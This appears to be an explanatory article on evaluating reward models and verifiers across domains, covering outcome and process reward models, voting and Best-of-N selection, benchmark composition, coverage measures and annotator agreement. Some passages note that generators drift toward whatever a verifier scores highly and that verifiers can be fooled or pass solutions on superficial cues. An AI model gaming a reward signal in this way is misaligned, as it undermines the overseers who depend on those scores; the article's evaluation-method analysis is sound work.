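# Evaluating reward models and verifiers across many domains

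## What reward models and verifiers do, and why one field is not enough

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and a proposed answer and scores the answer's quality. Most reward models are language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) that developers have retrained to output a number or a verdict. Researchers usually call a reward model a verifier when its score represents correctness. They also use the term for ordinary programs that check correctness, such as a script that compares a final number with an answer key.

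The best-known reward models score replies by human preference rather than correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual method for chat assistants, in which people compare two replies to the same prompt and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Verifiers for reasoning learn from labels of right and wrong instead. Correctness doesn't depend on taste, but recognising a correct chemistry answer may require some knowledge of chemistry, and most verifiers have learned from mathematics.

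### Choosing answers and training models

A language model that answers the same question several times, with some randomness, will produce different solutions. This model is called the generator, and each solution it writes, with step-by-step reasoning and a final answer, is a candidate solution. A verifier can score the candidates so that the system returns a good one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early version at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time they sampled another 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. This improved performance about as much as using a generator 30 times larger.

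The other main use is in training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward answers become more likely. Sometimes a simple program can supply the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the examples of unit tests for code and known answers for mathematics, and point out that such checkers are little help where nobody has an answer to check against. A learned reward model can still give a score there. (Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which is close to the first use.)

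Reinforcement learning demands more of a verifier than picking among candidates does, because the generator changes during training. It shifts towards whatever scores well, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the reward model must then extrapolate to text further and further from its own training data. Picking among candidates leaves the generator fixed but has a milder form of the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 candidates and fell after that, probably because a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

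### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on whether each solution's final answer is right, and it gives the whole solution one score. A six-step answer to a tax question might get 0.83. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps and scores each step. The same answer might get 0.97, 0.95, 0.12 and so on, which points to a problem at step three.

The names come from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Usage has been loose since then. Lambert points out that some ORMs make a prediction after every token (a word or fragment of a word) and others only once per solution. Either way, the label comes from the final answer,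 so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning can be labeled correct, a problem Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged at the start.

Verifiers also differ in how they produce the score. A discriminative verifier outputs a number directly, such as 0.31. A generative verifier first writes out a check and then gives a verdict, for example "Step 2 applies the time limit for contract claims, but this is a negligence claim. Is the answer correct? No." In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) turn this verdict into a score by dividing the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" at the verdict by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They then average the scores from several sampled checks, ten in their multi-domain experiments. An ORM or a PRM can be either discriminative or generative, which gives four types. In their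 comparison of these types across 14 domains, the generative ORM did best overall.

Finally, verifiers differ in whether they see the correct answer. A reference-based verifier checks whether a solution matches a given answer, such as whether "so the fourth option holds" matches the reference "option D". A reference-free verifier gets only the question and the solution, and must work out whether option D is right. Only reference-free verifiers are useful for choosing among answers to new questions, because there would be no need to choose if the reference were already known. Reference-based verifiers can still supply rewards in training or grade tests. Because the two tasks differ, high accuracy at matching answers to a reference is weak evidence that a verifier can judge reasoning without one.

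### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but ranking solutions requires a single score for each one. If a four-step solution gets step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the minimum is 0.2, the mean is 0.7 and the last step's score is 0.8. The minimum rates a solution by its worst step, which suits a proof but heavily penalizes a solution that corrects an earlier mistake. In that case, the last step's score may be a better guide. The mean can hide one fatal error among many sound but trivial steps.

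The choice of rule may matter less in practice than this suggests. Lee and colleagues tried the minimum, the mean, the product and the last step and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. But Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the best rule seemed to depend on how developers built the PRM, so evaluators should at least report which rule they used.

### Three ways to pick an answer

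Majority voting returns the most common answer among the candidate solutions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency. The method needs no verifier, extra training or human labels, so it is the natural baseline for any verifier.

Weighted majority voting counts each candidate's vote in proportion to its verifier score. If candidate $i$ has final answer $a_i$ and score $s_i$, the rule returns the answer $a$ with the largest total $\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i$.

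Best-of-N ignores agreement between candidates. It samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest $s_i$.

Here is an invented case with six candidates for one multiple-choice question:

| Candidate | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 |
| 2 | A | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | 0.20 |
| 4 | B | 0.60 |
| 5 | B | 0.55 |
| 6 | C | 0.90 |

Majority voting returns A, with three votes. Under weighted majority voting A has 0.75, B has 1.15 and C has 0.90, so the answer is B. Best-of-N returns C. (Five candidates would be too few for a three-way disagreement without ties: B needs two candidates to outweigh C's single higher score, and A then needs three to win the plain vote.)

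If B is correct, the same verifier scores give the right answer under weighted voting and the wrong one under Best-of-N. Best-of-N depends only on how the verifier ranks the candidates, while weighted voting also depends on how far apart their scores are. Squaring every score keeps the candidates in the same order, so Best-of-N still returns C. But B's total falls to about 0.66 against 0.81 for C, so weighted voting now returns C as well.

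On real data the gap can be small. Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered the final-answer error by only about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored sample. They also noted that both kinds of voting require a program that can tell when two final answers are the same. This is easy for whole numbers and lettered options but harder for a clinical note or a contract clause, where Best-of-N may be the only one of the three rules that applies without further work.

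Oracle accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is right. It is the upper limit for every selection method, because no method can pick a right answer when every candidate is wrong. Headroom is the gap between the accuracy of majority voting and oracle accuracy. If majority voting gets 60 out of 100 questions right and oracle accuracy is 85%, a verifier can improve on majority voting by at most 25 questions.

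### How mathematics became the test bed

The early verifier work needed a large supply of problems whose answers a computer could check. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take between two and eight steps. The final answers are whole numbers, so a computer can grade a solution by comparing two strings. Uesato and colleagues used only GSM8K, explaining that judging reasoning steps takes annotators who know the field, and that recruiting them is a large cost before any experiment can begin. Even in grade-school arithmetic, they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

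Their results also show why mathematics was a convenient field for this work. With 96 samples per problem, majority voting had a final-answer error of 22.3%. An ORM cut this to 14.8% and a PRM to 14.1%. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The paper warns that this may be specific to the dataset. The warning is plausible because bad reasoning in GSM8K rarely produces the right whole number by accident, so a right answer is decent evidence of right steps. A right answer is weaker evidence on a test with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

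Better step labels followed, again in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared supervision of final results with supervision of each step, and its human step labels, known as PRM800K, became a standard training set. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a new best result from rewarding each correct step. Human labels are expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common alternative, which is to sample many continuations from a given step and count the step as reliable if they often reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced over 1.5 million step labels with no human annotation. Combined with weighted voting, the resulting verifier raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro model on MATH500, a set of harder problems,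 from 51% to 69.4%.

So mathematics already had problems, labels and published baselines for each new method to use. ProcessBench, the standard test for locating errors, also uses mathematics, and requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. Lee and colleagues observed that researchers had studied verifiers mainly on mathematics and similar material, although wrong answers may do the most harm in law and medicine. In September 2026, *PRO-Step* (2026) still described PRM research as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is correct.

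A verifier that works well in mathematics may not work well in other fields. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, and suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Cues that help a verifier judge arithmetic may not help it judge a legal argument.

The errors also differ in kind. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) includes a sample note in which the verifier gave a score of 0.0067 to a line about treatment that the generator had made up. The line reads well, and only a comparison with the source material could show that it was made up. The same note left an MRI scan out of the plan. Scores for individual lines can't fully capture an omission, so the verifier had a separate score for completeness. In *PRO-Step*, where the generator looks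 up documents as it reasons, each step must be logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for biology laboratory protocols, judges each step and, separately, the whole protocol.

Work across many fields at once is recent. *VersaPRM* (2025) is a PRM trained on synthetic reasoning from many domains, because PRMs trained on mathematics had been found to improve results little in other fields. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options in 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues used the same test for their comparison and added separate sets in graduate-level science, medicine and law. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists process benchmarks for medical and scientific reasoning. There is now some evidence for law, medicine and biology, but much less than for mathematics, and a good deal of it rests on multiple-choice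 questions and labels that other language models produced.

### What an evaluator has to settle

Testing a verifier in 14 fields involves more than running the mathematics test 14 times. The evaluator has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, since the early answers limit the later ones:

1. Which domains should the test include? A domain is a group of test questions that the evaluator treats as one field, and domain coverage is how much of the intended range of use those groups represent.
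2. Which generators should write the candidate solutions, and who or what decides that a step in a legal or medical argument is wrong?
3. How can scores be fair when the generator finds some domains much harder than others, and the headroom differs with them?
4. How should the domain results combine into one figure, and how uncertain is that figure?
5. Has the verifier, or the base model underneath it, already met the test questions or close copies of them in training? This is contamination.
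6. How well does the verifier work in a domain absent from its training data? This is transfer, and a test on familiar domains can't measure it.
7. Which kind of verifier does best when the training data and the test conditions are the same for all?
8. Does a good score at picking answers carry over to the job the verifier will actually do, such as supplying rewards in reinforcement learning?
9. How general a claim about the verifier can all of this support?

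## Choosing the domains and measuring how much they cover

It is safer to write down the claim first and then derive the domains from it. Starting from an existing test set makes it easy to describe the result too broadly. For example, a verifier that scores well on a set of health questions might be reported as one that "works in medicine".

The health questions in MMLU-Pro are exam questions with lettered options, so a good score on them supports a claim about picking options in health exams. A clinic would probably care more about whether the verifier can detect an unsafe dose in a paragraph of advice or a test result missing from a summary. To choose domains for testing a medical claim, the evaluator lists who will use the verifier, what text it will judge, which generators will write that text, and what happens after it gives a score. Each kind of text on that list needs its own test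 questions.

A claim like "works in any field with checkable answers" is harder to evaluate, because nobody can test every field. The evaluator first has to define "checkable". A multiple-choice answer probably counts, as does a program with unit tests, but a diagnosis with two defensible answers may not. The next step is to list the fields where checkable answers occur and draw the test fields from that list, ideally at random. If the evaluator instead picks fields with convenient question sets, the evaluation will mostly cover subjects that have university exams.

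### A subject name is only one axis

An evaluation that varies only the subject of its questions can miss large failures that appear when other properties vary, such as the answer format. One law question may offer ten options while another requires a page of advice, and each can have more in common with a history question in the same format than with the other law question.

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VerifierBench, which tests whether verifiers can match a response to a reference answer. It covers seven answer types: multiple-choice options, numbers, short answers, formulas, answers in several parts, sequences and binary answers. The marking rules differ between types. For example, an equivalent formula normally counts as correct, but not if the question was to simplify the expression. Testing a verifier only on multiple-choice questions would not show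 whether it can make this distinction.

**Kind of reasoning.** In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) tested PRMs on planning problems such as stacking blocks in a target order. The PRM had to find the first wrong step, and its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A PRM trained on the human step labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 on ProcessBench but only 0.8 on planning, where it accepted nearly every solution. A stronger mathematics PRM fell from 73.5 to 30.7. An evaluator who chose domains from a list of school subjects would have missed these drops. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, since Pisano and Navigli used templates to translate the planning steps from a formal language.

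**Solution length.** The evidence that length affects accuracy is weaker. In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li compared reward models on pairs of responses in four domains. A generative verifier chose the right response 65.7% of the time in reasoning and 62.4% in writing, while the best discriminative model scored 65.9% in reasoning and 67.7% in writing. The writing responses were the longest, at 1,454 tokens on average, and Zhou and Li suggest length as a possible cause. But writing differs from reasoning in many other ways, so a proper test would vary length within one domain.

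In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which covers human preference and correctness. The preference part includes over 121 languages, although 8,842 of its 16,038 comparisons are in English. The correctness part uses English benchmarks, so PPE provides little evidence about judging correctness in other languages, such as Russian. It uses responses from four language models, because Frick and colleagues expected a stronger model's answers to be harder to judge. By contrast, the main evaluation set in *VersaPRM* covers 14 subjects, but one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote all the candidate solutions.

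For chat reward models, coverage also depends on which quality the score is supposed to reflect. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small classifiers could read six qualities, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, from a reward model's internal representation of a response. For one model, RM-Gemma-2B, accuracy was 74.5% for correctness and 54.5% for harmlessness. Anyone evaluating verifiers should keep the correctness result separate from the rest.

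Testing every combination of 14 subjects, seven answer formats, four generators and two languages is impractical, because there are 784 combinations and 100 questions for each would make 78,400. A smaller design varies the subject while holding the format, generator and language fixed, then holds the subject fixed and varies each of the other three in turn. This takes 24 combinations and 2,400 questions, but it misses failures that appear only in certain combinations, such as trouble with long formulas in one particular language.

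### What the existing test sets contain

The designers of these five public test sets drew their domains in very different ways:

| Test set | Domains | Size | Answer format | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 14 subject groups | 12,032 questions | Multiple choice, up to ten options | Answer key, reviewed by experts |
| PPE, correctness subset | General knowledge, mathematics, science, coding, instruction following | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Options, mathematical answers, code, text that must follow instructions | Each source benchmark's own checker |
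| MR-Ben | Mathematics, biology, physics, medicine, chemistry, logic, programming | 5,975 questions | Step-by-step solutions that may contain an error | Reference annotations of the first wrong step |
| VerifierBench | Knowledge, mathematics, science, general reasoning | Selected from about 1.3 million responses | Seven types | Human annotators, after models voted to filter out easier cases |
| RMGAP | Chat, writing, reasoning, safety | 1,097 instances, four responses each | Free text | Built in: each prompt targets one response's style |

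MMLU-Pro supplies questions and an answer key, so the evaluator still has to generate candidate solutions. PPE supplies the candidates as well. Frick and colleagues mostly kept prompts for which between 10% and 90% of the 32 responses were correct, which removes cases where a verifier has little or nothing to choose between. They aimed for 512 prompts per benchmark and treated all of MMLU-Pro as a single domain, general knowledge. If PPE's MMLU-Pro prompts were spread evenly over the 14 subjects, law would have about 37, too few for a useful law score.

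MR-Ben sets a harder task: according to the survey *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model must find, explain and fix the error in a solution. A PRM that outputs only numbers can't explain or fix errors, so Pisano and Navigli used only the part about finding the first wrong step, and reported results for six subjects. The strong mathematics PRM mentioned above scored 55.5 in mathematics, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic.

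VerifierBench tests only reference-based verifiers, and it is hard by design. *CompassVerifier* first discarded every response on which three fairly small models agreed, then used a larger model to filter out more. Most of the test set comes from the responses that remained, so a verifier that scores 80% on it would probably score higher on ordinary responses.

RMGAP is the clearest example of misleading domain names. Its "reasoning" domain consists of mathematics and coding tasks, but Zhou and Li checked the responses for correctness and varied only their style, so the right choice is the response whose style fits the prompt. Its "safety" domain contains harmless prompts that look worrying, and excludes standard refusals. The best model picked the right response out of four 49.3% of the time. This score helps show how well the model follows stated preferences, but it is almost no evidence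 of how well it judges whether an answer is true.

VerifierBench and MMLU-Pro both exclude proofs and open-ended problems, and VerifierBench also excludes numerical answers with unclear tolerances. An evaluator who combined the two sets would still have no tasks that resemble writing a legal memo.

### MMLU-Pro in detail

Much multi-domain work depends on MMLU-Pro, so its composition matters. To build it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) merged the 57 subjects of an older test, MMLU, into 14: mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, biology, health, psychology, economics, business, computer science, law, history, philosophy and "other". They ran eight language models on the old questions and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added questions from a website of science and engineering problems and from two datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.

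The team used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options. In the final set, 83% of questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47 per question. A blind guess is therefore right about 11% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option test.

At least four of the 14 subjects depend heavily on calculation. Wang and colleagues list mathematics, physics and engineering as focused on reasoning, and history, law and psychology as heavy on knowledge. Chemistry also depends heavily on calculation, and *VersaPRM* treats it as close to mathematics. Business, economics and computer science are probably mixed, and "other" isn't a field. An average that counts every subject equally therefore gives calculation-heavy subjects at least 4/14 of the weight, or about 29%.

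This grouping shows up in verifier results. *VersaPRM* reports that weighted majority voting with a mathematics PRM beat plain majority voting by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. In biology, psychology, law, history and philosophy, the gain was below 0.7 points. A verifier's success in physics and chemistry is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in domains that don't rely on calculation.

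A subject's score can also depend on where its questions came from. GPT-4o answered 74.7% of the physics questions correctly but only 55.0% of the engineering ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to the questions added from websites, which need complicated derivations. An engineering set from another source could be much easier. Wang and colleagues also examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation. A verifier that only checks whether each step follows from the last would presumably miss many of the errors caused by missing knowledge.

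In the expert review, Wang and colleagues counted 844 incorrect answers, 2,266 supposedly wrong options that were in fact correct, and 1,263 unsuitable questions across the four sources. They corrected or removed these. But for the wrong options they relied on another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to flag suspicious cases for the experts, so correct options that the model failed to flag may remain. Such errors are particularly bad for testing verifiers, because a verifier loses marks for rightly favouring the mislabelled option.

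Duplicates are a smaller problem overall, but they are concentrated in a few subjects. *VersaPRM* drew 150 questions per subject, 2,100 in total, and discarded 41 as duplicates. Biology lost 23, or 15% of its questions, and health lost ten, while eight subjects lost none. Leaving duplicates in would overstate the size of the biology sample.

### Weighted coverage

There is no standard measure of domain coverage for verifiers. The two measures below are illustrations, and they answer different questions.

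Weighted coverage starts with a list of cells, where a cell is one combination of subject, format, language and so on that matters for the intended use. Cell $c$ gets a weight $w_c$ for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. If the test has $n_c$ questions in that cell, and $m$ is the minimum number that counts as enough, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{c:\,n_c \ge m} w_c.$$

Here is an invented example for a verifier that will check a medical assistant's answers:

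| Cell | Weight | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, English | 0.10 | 800 |
| Short written answers to clinicians, English | 0.35 | 120 |
| Dose calculations, English | 0.15 | 150 |
| Summaries of patient records, English | 0.25 | 0 |
| Short written answers, Spanish | 0.15 | 40 |

If a cell needs at least 100 questions to count, the first three cells count and coverage is 0.60. An evaluator who used only the exam questions would have coverage of 0.10, and adding another 10,000 exam questions wouldn't change that. This is the measure's main advantage, because evaluators can otherwise easily advertise a large total number of questions.

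Coverage depends heavily on the minimum, though. Raising it to 150 excludes the short English answers and reduces coverage to 0.25, while lowering it to 40 includes the Spanish cell and brings coverage to 0.75. A minimum of 100 is already lenient, because 100 questions give a 95% margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way for a verifier that is right about 70% of the time. The evaluator should set the minimum before looking at the results, based on how precise each cell's score needs to be.

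Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Weighting cells by how often they occur gives almost no weight to rare but dangerous cases, such as dosing for newborns. Weighting them by the harm a mistake would cause gives such cases more weight, but somebody has to estimate the harm. It's also easy to define cells so broadly that everything looks covered. For these reasons, the list of uncovered cells is more informative than the total, and an evaluator should publish both. Coverage doesn't measure performance, so a verifier could fail in every cell of a test with coverage of 1.

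### The effective number of domains

Some domains in a test may be redundant. If verifiers always rank in the same order in physics, chemistry and engineering, testing them in all three gives roughly the same comparison as testing them in one. The effective number of domains measures this redundancy.

Suppose several verifiers have a score in each of $k$ domains. For each pair of domains, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. This produces a $k \times k$ correlation matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, which describe how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The effective number is

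$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the domains are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is $k$. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is $k$, the others are zero and the result is 1. There is no need to calculate the eigenvalues, because their sum is always $k$ and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. When every pair has the same correlation $r$, the formula becomes

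$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r^2}.$$

Adding more domains of the same kind soon stops helping. Five domains correlated at 0.8 give $5/(1+4\times 0.64)$, or about 1.4. Fourteen give only 1.5, and the figure stays below $1/0.64$, about 1.56, however many are added.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, published a table large enough to try this on. It reprints the PPE correctness scores of 16 scorers and adds the developers' own PRM, for 17 scorers in five domains. They didn't calculate an effective number, but applying the formula to their table gives about 2.0. One of the 17 is a crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which scored far below the others in most domains. Leaving it out changes the picture:

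| | All 17 scorers | Without the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, MMLU-Pro and MATH | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Correlation, MMLU-Pro and GPQA (science) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, MATH and GPQA | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, MMLU-Pro and MBPP-Plus (coding) | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Correlation, MBPP-Plus and IFEval (instruction following) | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Effective number of domains | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The results in the first three rows are fairly robust. These scorers rank in much the same order in general knowledge, mathematics and science. The link between coding and the other domains came almost entirely from one bad model. Claude 3.5 with one judging prompt had the best score in mathematics, 0.86, but got only 0.54 in coding, where the best score was 0.74.

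The effective number for PPE is between two and three, but that range understates the uncertainty. With 17 scorers, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.39 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The scorers also aren't independent, since the table includes Claude 3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 twice each with different prompts.

The MR-Ben scores from Pisano and Navigli are even less reliable. They include nine PRMs with complete results in six subjects, but the effective number of subjects is only about 1.4, or about 2.1 without one very weak PRM. Seven of the nine PRMs share the same base model, so the scores come close to comparing training recipes for a single model.

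Small samples of verifiers also bias the effective number of domains downward. With $n$ verifiers it can never exceed $n-1$, so a table of six verifiers in 14 domains can't show more than five effective domains, however different the fields are. Chance correlations also lower it, so five independent domains scored with 17 verifiers would come out at around four. Noise in the scores raises it instead. If each domain has few questions, random error weakens the correlations and makes the domains look more distinct than they are, so a worse test could produce a higher effective number.

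A more basic limitation is that correlation ignores the level of the scores. Suppose every verifier scores 20 points lower in law than in history. The correlation could still be 1, and law would then add nothing to the effective number. Someone choosing between two verifiers could skip the law questions, but a law firm deciding whether to use one would need them. The effective number is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, while weighted coverage is more relevant to deciding whether to deploy one.

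### Many domains or a few deep ones

With a budget of 2,100 questions, an evaluator could test 14 domains with 150 questions each or four domains with 525 each. For a verifier that is right about 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error in each domain is about 7 percentage points with 150 questions and 4 with 525.

The broad design is better at finding severe failures. If a verifier fails badly in only one of 14 fields, a random sample of four fields will miss it 71% of the time. Detecting such a failure doesn't take many questions. The PRM that scored 0.8 on planning would have looked broken after a few dozen.

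But 150 questions are too few to settle small differences. In *VersaPRM*'s comparison, the mathematics PRM gained 0.35 points in law and 0.20 in history, and the order of those two gains isn't meaningful. Having more questions per field also allows more variety within it. With 525 medical questions, an evaluator can include dose calculations, written answers and more than one generator, and can have specialists check the labels. A broad test built from a single multiple-choice source covers 14 subjects in only one format.

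For a claim about one field, such as "works in medicine", testing that field in depth is better than testing more fields. The 13 other subjects in MMLU-Pro add little support for the claim, and the money is better spent on the uncovered medical cells.

To support a claim that holds in any field, an evaluator should cover a broad range of domains before testing any of them in depth. This doesn't have to mean adding more academic subjects. If the evaluation already includes mathematics and physics, a planning or coding domain will probably add more breadth than engineering would. The evaluator can then test more deeply in the fields with the most weight and in those with the lowest scores. This second stage needs new questions because the lowest of 14 noisy scores is usually low partly by chance, and reusing the questions that produced it would exaggerate the field's weakness.

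## Collecting solutions and labelling them in every domain

After choosing the domains, evaluators collect generators' solutions to the questions, split them into steps, select a balanced set and label it. If they do any of this differently for law than for physics, the verifier's scores will differ between the two domains, even if it judges both equally well.

The main example is *LSR-Ben*, a test set for locating errors, for which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,595 solutions in nine subdomains. Four are sciences, with questions from MMLU-Pro, and five are kinds of logical reasoning, each with questions from its own dataset. As in ProcessBench, the verifier must name the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Later errors don't count, because it is often unclear whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong.

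### Sampling, splitting and balancing

Sun and colleagues used 15 generators, from a small Llama model to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and gave them all the same prompt within each dataset. With only one generator, an evaluator can't tell whether a verifier also works on solutions written in another model's style. The main test set in *VersaPRM* uses a single generator, but the paper also tests the verifier on law solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, where using it gave a slight gain over majority voting.

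Mixing generators can also make a solution's label predictable from the model that wrote it, because strong models make fewer mistakes. In inductive reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 36 of the flawed solutions and eight of the correct ones, while Qwen3-235B wrote 14 correct ones and no flawed ones. Always guessing the more common label for each generator would be right for 73% of the 400 inductive solutions. The same method would be right for 57% in biology, about what chance would produce with 15 generators. A verifier that recognised writing styles could therefore score higher in inductive reasoning without checking the solutions. Taking equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each generator would prevent this, but it takes a lot of sampling to find enough mistakes by the strong models.

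Generators also divide their solutions into steps differently, with one writing a line per step and another putting four inferences in a paragraph. To make the steps more uniform, Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to insert new breaks without rewriting the text. They examined 360 solutions by hand and found that the steps were more uniform. The model altered the content in under 1% of cases, and they excluded any solution whose final answer changed.

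Solution length still varies by subdomain, averaging 8.0 steps in mixed reasoning and 21.1 in deductive reasoning, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench. Guessing at random which step is wrong would succeed about one time in eight in mixed reasoning and one in 21 in deductive reasoning, so a low score in deductive reasoning may be partly due to length.

To balance the data, the team used Qwen3-32B to check the final answers, then sampled solutions with both right and wrong ones. Each subdomain has 179 to 210 flawed solutions out of about 400. Without this balancing, a verifier that accepts everything would look accurate wherever the generators do well.

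### What human annotators agree on

The science annotators had a bachelor's degree in the subject. The logic annotators came from a professional company and also had degrees. Three people worked on each solution, marking the first wrong step, the type of error and the reason. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could either change their own label or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided again.

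The team discarded a solution if all three labels still differed. It also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. These two rules removed about 15% of the solutions. Annotators earned $2 per solution, so labelling roughly 4,200 solutions three times each would cost about $25,000, before any extra pay for cross-checking.

A knowledge error is a false statement brought in from outside the question, while a factual error is a statement that contradicts the question. A logical error is a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a computational error is a miscalculation.

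| Subdomain | All three annotators agree | Knowledge | Factual | Computational | Logical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 76.2% | 43.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Chemistry | 82.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 44.1% | 5.6% |
| Computer science | 81.0% | 27.1% | 21.1% | 3.0% | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| Deductive | 76.2% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 1.0% |
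| Inductive | 92.1% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 80.7% | 1.5% |
| Abductive | 81.1% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Analogical | 79.1% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 72.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 1.5% |

A verifier that is good at arithmetic and little else would have a chance of catching almost half of the chemistry errors but only about one in 20 of the biology errors. Averaging the two subjects into a "science" score would hide this difference.

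The agreement figures may be less reassuring than they look, because they appear to describe the labels after discussion and discards. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed independently. It gives 76.4% agreement for the whole set, but the nine subdomains average 80.8%. Agreement is also lower on flawed solutions, where it matters most. In physics, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of correct solutions but 79.9% of flawed ones. In mixed reasoning, the figures were 80.5% and 63.5%.

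Annotators who work independently can agree much less often. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ran a pilot in which six annotators labelled 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step of the error. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%.

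The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and drops it. The team decided that abandoning an approach isn't an error, but making a false claim while exploring is. Other fields need their own version of this rule. For instance, a legal answer may set out a bad argument in order to reject it. A pilot is the easiest way to find out that annotators differ in how they label such cases.

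Raw percentages also mislead when most labels are the same. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa correct for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful. Chance agreement was already 74.7%, so kappa was only 0.379. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians labelled 5,763 steps of medical reasoning twice, with almost the same raw agreement of 84.7%. Their kappa was 0.69, which implies chance agreement of around 51%. The legal labels were therefore less reliable than the medical ones, despite the similar raw agreement.

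### How verifiers did on LSR-Ben

Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 general language models. Scores are again harmonic means of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. A selection of the results:

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Biology | Chemistry | Deductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 32.5 | 22.2 | 33.9 |
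| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 44.3 | 22.4 | 11.3 | 39.3 |
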